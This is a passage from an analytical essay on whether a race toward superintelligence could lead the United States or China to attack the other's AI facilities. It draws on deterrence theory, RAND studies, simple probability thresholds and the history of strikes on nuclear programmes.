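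The case for a preventive strike depends on superintelligence cancelling nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts would happen. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a state could escape deterrence only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers neither likely, even with AI far more capable than people.

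A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons would destroy them all only 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed 74% of the time. Fearon argues that nobody could know beforehand which figure was right, because no one can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender can also add decoys, randomize its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

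A perfect defence would be similarly difficult, since missiles can change course unpredictably and states can deliver a bomb in other ways. Russia has already worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic power counts against a nuclear state. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule fraction of its economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

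If a state that loses the AI race can still destroy its rival's cities, the winner can't take everything from it, which weakens the commitment problem considerably. The loser may still have to give up a good deal. Fearon accepts that an early lead in AI could help a state seize disputed territory, for example by making American forces in the western Pacific easier to hit at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could disable its rival's communications, when the rival couldn't do the same, could also benefit, at least for a while. Fearon worries more about terrorists gaining biological weapons, and about AI helping small groups spread distrust, than about war between great powers.

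Even if Fearon is right that deterrence would hold, leaders could believe it was about to fail. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. A government that feared a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were impossible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

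In RAND exercises, participants advised on an imagined AI crisis, and those who believed that the first state to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). This is a little evidence that beliefs matter, but the players faced no real consequences, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

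### How sure would an attacker have to be?

A simple calculation brings these objections together. Let p be the chance that a state which does nothing ends up at its rival's mercy. If it attacks, there is a chance w that nuclear war follows. If nuclear war doesn't follow, there is a chance k that the attack removes the danger for good. Treat nuclear war and being at the rival's mercy as equally bad. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of p, and attacking has an expected loss of w + (1 − w)(1 − k)p. Attacking is better only if p is above

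w / [1 − (1 − w)(1 − k)]

| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war (w) | Needed p if the attack works 20% of the time | If it works 50% of the time | If it works 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% | 12% |
| 30% | 68% | 46% | 35% |

Delaney's 50% chance of a decisive advantage is his own estimate. Suppose a Chinese leader shared it, thought the United States 80% likely to get superintelligence alone, and thought it 50% likely to use the advantage to crush China. Multiplying the three gives 20%, just above the middle threshold of 18%. One reader told Delaney that after studying the question he put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because reliably cancelling a rival's nuclear deterrent is so hard. At 10%, the product is 4%, far below the threshold. If losing the race would be only half as bad as nuclear war, as Fearon's argument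 suggests it might be, every threshold doubles and even the 20% no longer justifies an attack.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry better able to survive attack, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This would lower k. If dispersing data centres and adding spare capacity cut k from 50% to 20%, the attacker would need to be 36% sure, instead of 18%, to justify attacking. Mazarr would combine this with formal promises by both governments not to attack each other's AI projects.

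The most direct assessment of the risk comes from RAND. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and rated the probability of war as low in absolute terms. They judged an attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI more likely than an attack to prevent one. Both findings remain in a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

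RAND's framework, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, depends on the expected shift in power, how well each way of preventing it would work, what prevention would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three are close to p, k and w above. The fourth matters because a government that expects war anyway gives up less by starting it. Clark also reports RAND's view that slow adoption of AI by armies and businesses would lower the risk by giving rivals time to catch up.

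It is surprising that a state with a monopoly on advanced AI would be the more likely attacker, because the case for striking first is usually about the laggard. But a state that already has advanced AI knows what its AI can do, and may expect to win with few losses. A laggard has to guess what its rival's AI can do, and the rival may already be stronger. One large historical case counts against the finding. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, although *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others saw a logic for preventive war.

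Beliefs about AI also seem less extreme in Beijing than the argument requires. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current language models will lead to superintelligence. It also says that Chinese intelligence will probably follow American projects closely, so Chinese opinion could change quickly if American capabilities did.

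### Can a leader promise restraint?

The leader could reduce p directly by convincing its rival that it wouldn't abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as not threatening another country's existence even when AI would make that easy. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to avoid war, not that it is the best one.

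A promise can be credible because breaking it would do the government harm, for instance to its reputation. This works poorly when the gain from breaking the promise is enormous. Suppose that a government loses 5 by breaking a public promise, and that dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. Both kinds would make the promise, and the aggressive one would later break it, so the promise should not change the rival's estimate of American intentions. Patell and Guest call the general difficulty the power shift problem, in which losses that seem large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so seemed to help the United States.

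A separate difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. Most models of signalling assume that intentions are fixed, so an action that reveals them today is also evidence of what the state will want later. But elections and appointments replace the people who made a promise, and the same people may want different things once they have more power. If each new president has a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that five in a row keep it is 59%. Even a rival who fully trusted the current president would therefore have good reason to worry.

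Patell and Guest see two ways around this problem. First, the promise doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. On the same numbers, there is an 81% chance that two presidents in a row would keep it. Second, the rival doesn't have to be certain that the promise will be kept. Its fear depends on the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. In the example above, lowering the last probability from 50% to 40% cuts p from 20% to 16%, below the 18% threshold for an attack. Restraint therefore helps most when the rival is near the threshold. It would do little to reassure a government that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility.

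Actions that make abuse difficult would do more than signals, because they don't depend on who is in office. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees, and they consider the most effective versions speculative. Their nearer-term ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave. Delaney similarly hopes for an AI that refuses to help its own government disempower others. He also suggests that better lie detection might let leaders prove they mean to keep a treaty. But a rival would have to be able to inspect any of these safeguards, and the owner might be able to remove them.

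Patell and Guest argue that it makes sense to ask a government for promises even though companies build the technology, because rivals may not distinguish the companies from the state. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision before, when a rival was trying to build a nuclear bomb. About 20 states have had serious nuclear weapons programmes. Ten succeeded: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Another ten stopped or failed: Germany, Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, South Korea, Taiwan, Yugoslavia, Argentina and Brazil. The second list is debatable, and a looser definition including early research in countries such as Sweden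 would bring the total to about 30.

Foreign forces attacked four of the 20 programmes.

| Target | Attacks during a war already under way | Attacks outside one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1943 | None |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; US-led coalition, 1991 | Israel, 1981 |
| Syria | None | Israel, 2007 |
| Iran | Iraq, 1984 to 1988 | Israel and the United States, from June 2025 |

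Governments seriously considered attacking at least five more nuclear programmes. American officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and strikes on China's programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969. Egypt considered striking Israel's reactor in the 1960s, India considered striking Pakistan's facilities in the 1980s, and the United States considered striking North Korea's in 1994. So nine of 20 programmes faced an attack or a serious plan for one, but only three faced an attack outside an existing war.

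Israel began all three. It is widely believed to have had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East each time, so these cases fit RAND's view that states fight to keep a monopoly more readily than to prevent one. The rate may therefore reflect Israel's behaviour more than the risk to nuclear programmes in general. Four of the programmes belonged to Israel's declared enemies (Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya). Nobody attacked any of the other 16 outside a war, though German facilities were hit during one. Zero attacks on 16 programmes is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

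The strikes on Iran are the most recent and largest case. Israel attacked nuclear sites and military leaders on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran's ability to retaliate with conventional missiles had not prevented the attack. It fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on June 24. This did not settle the matter, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign with aims beyond the nuclear programme. Similarly, several historians think Israel's 1981 raid pushed Iraq into a bigger and more secret weapons effort.

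Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes, including those only considered, from 1941 to 2000. They found attacks more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic. In a 2016 formal model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, a rival can tolerate a programme that looks far from success, but the danger of war rises when success seems close.

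Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in 2014 how secrecy can lead to war. If a state's decision to build a weapon were fully visible, the threat of attack would deter it and there would be peace. When a state can build in secret, its rival may attack without good evidence and hit a country that isn't building anything. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Critics of MAIM raise the same problem, and it is probably more serious for AI, because a government can hide a better algorithm more easily than a uranium plant.

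AI and nuclear projects also both raise fears of a jump in power among rivals who can't trust each other's promises. China and the United States meet at least two of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions, since their interests diverge and China is autocratic, though they haven't fought each other directly since the Korean War.

The differences mostly make an attack on AI less likely. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended heavily on one reactor, while AI projects use many data centres, and developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. Uranium enrichment levels give a government a rough measure of how close its rival is to a bomb, but AI has no equivalent. Companies also use the same computers for ordinary business, so an attack would do damage well beyond the military. Most importantly, the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria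 and Iran, the three states attacked outside an existing war, could not do.

### An illustrative forecast

The event to forecast is an open military attack by the United States or China on the other's AI facilities within ten years, mainly to stop that rival's progress. Covert cyber operations don't count. They are much more likely, because states already use them against each other in peacetime.

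Three peacetime attacks on 20 nuclear programmes is a rate of 15% per programme. If each programme was exposed to attack for an average of 15 years, that is three attacks in 300 programme-years, or about 10% per decade, which is odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. Each adjustment below multiplies the odds, and the last row converts the result back to a probability. The multipliers are judgments, chosen to show what three reasonable analysts might say.

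| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting odds | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| AI projects are harder to observe and destroy | × 0.3 | × 0.6 | × 1 |
| The target can retaliate with nuclear weapons | × 0.05 | × 0.1 | × 0.3 |
| Leaders' fear of the rival's AI, compared with past fears of a rival's bomb | × 0.2 | × 0.5 | × 3 |
| Chance of an attack in ten years | 0.03% | 0.3% | 9% |

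The middle column gives about one chance in 300, which agrees with RAND's judgment that the risk is low. The high column gives about one in 11. Even if every multiplier in the middle column is right, the estimate is uncertain because there are so few nuclear cases. Three attacks on 20 programmes are compatible with a true rate of 3% to 38% per programme, and that range alone spreads the middle estimate from about 0.07% to 1.1%.

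Leaders' beliefs are the largest source of the gap between the columns. The middle column's multiplier for these beliefs is below one because neither government now seems to expect the other to gain a decisive advantage soon. If one of them came to expect this, and its fear of the rival's AI raised the odds of attack three times as much as fear of a rival's bomb did for past attackers, the middle estimate would rise from 0.3% to 2%. If its leaders also concluded that nuclear retaliation was unlikely, applying the high column's multiplier for that belief would raise the estimate to 6%.
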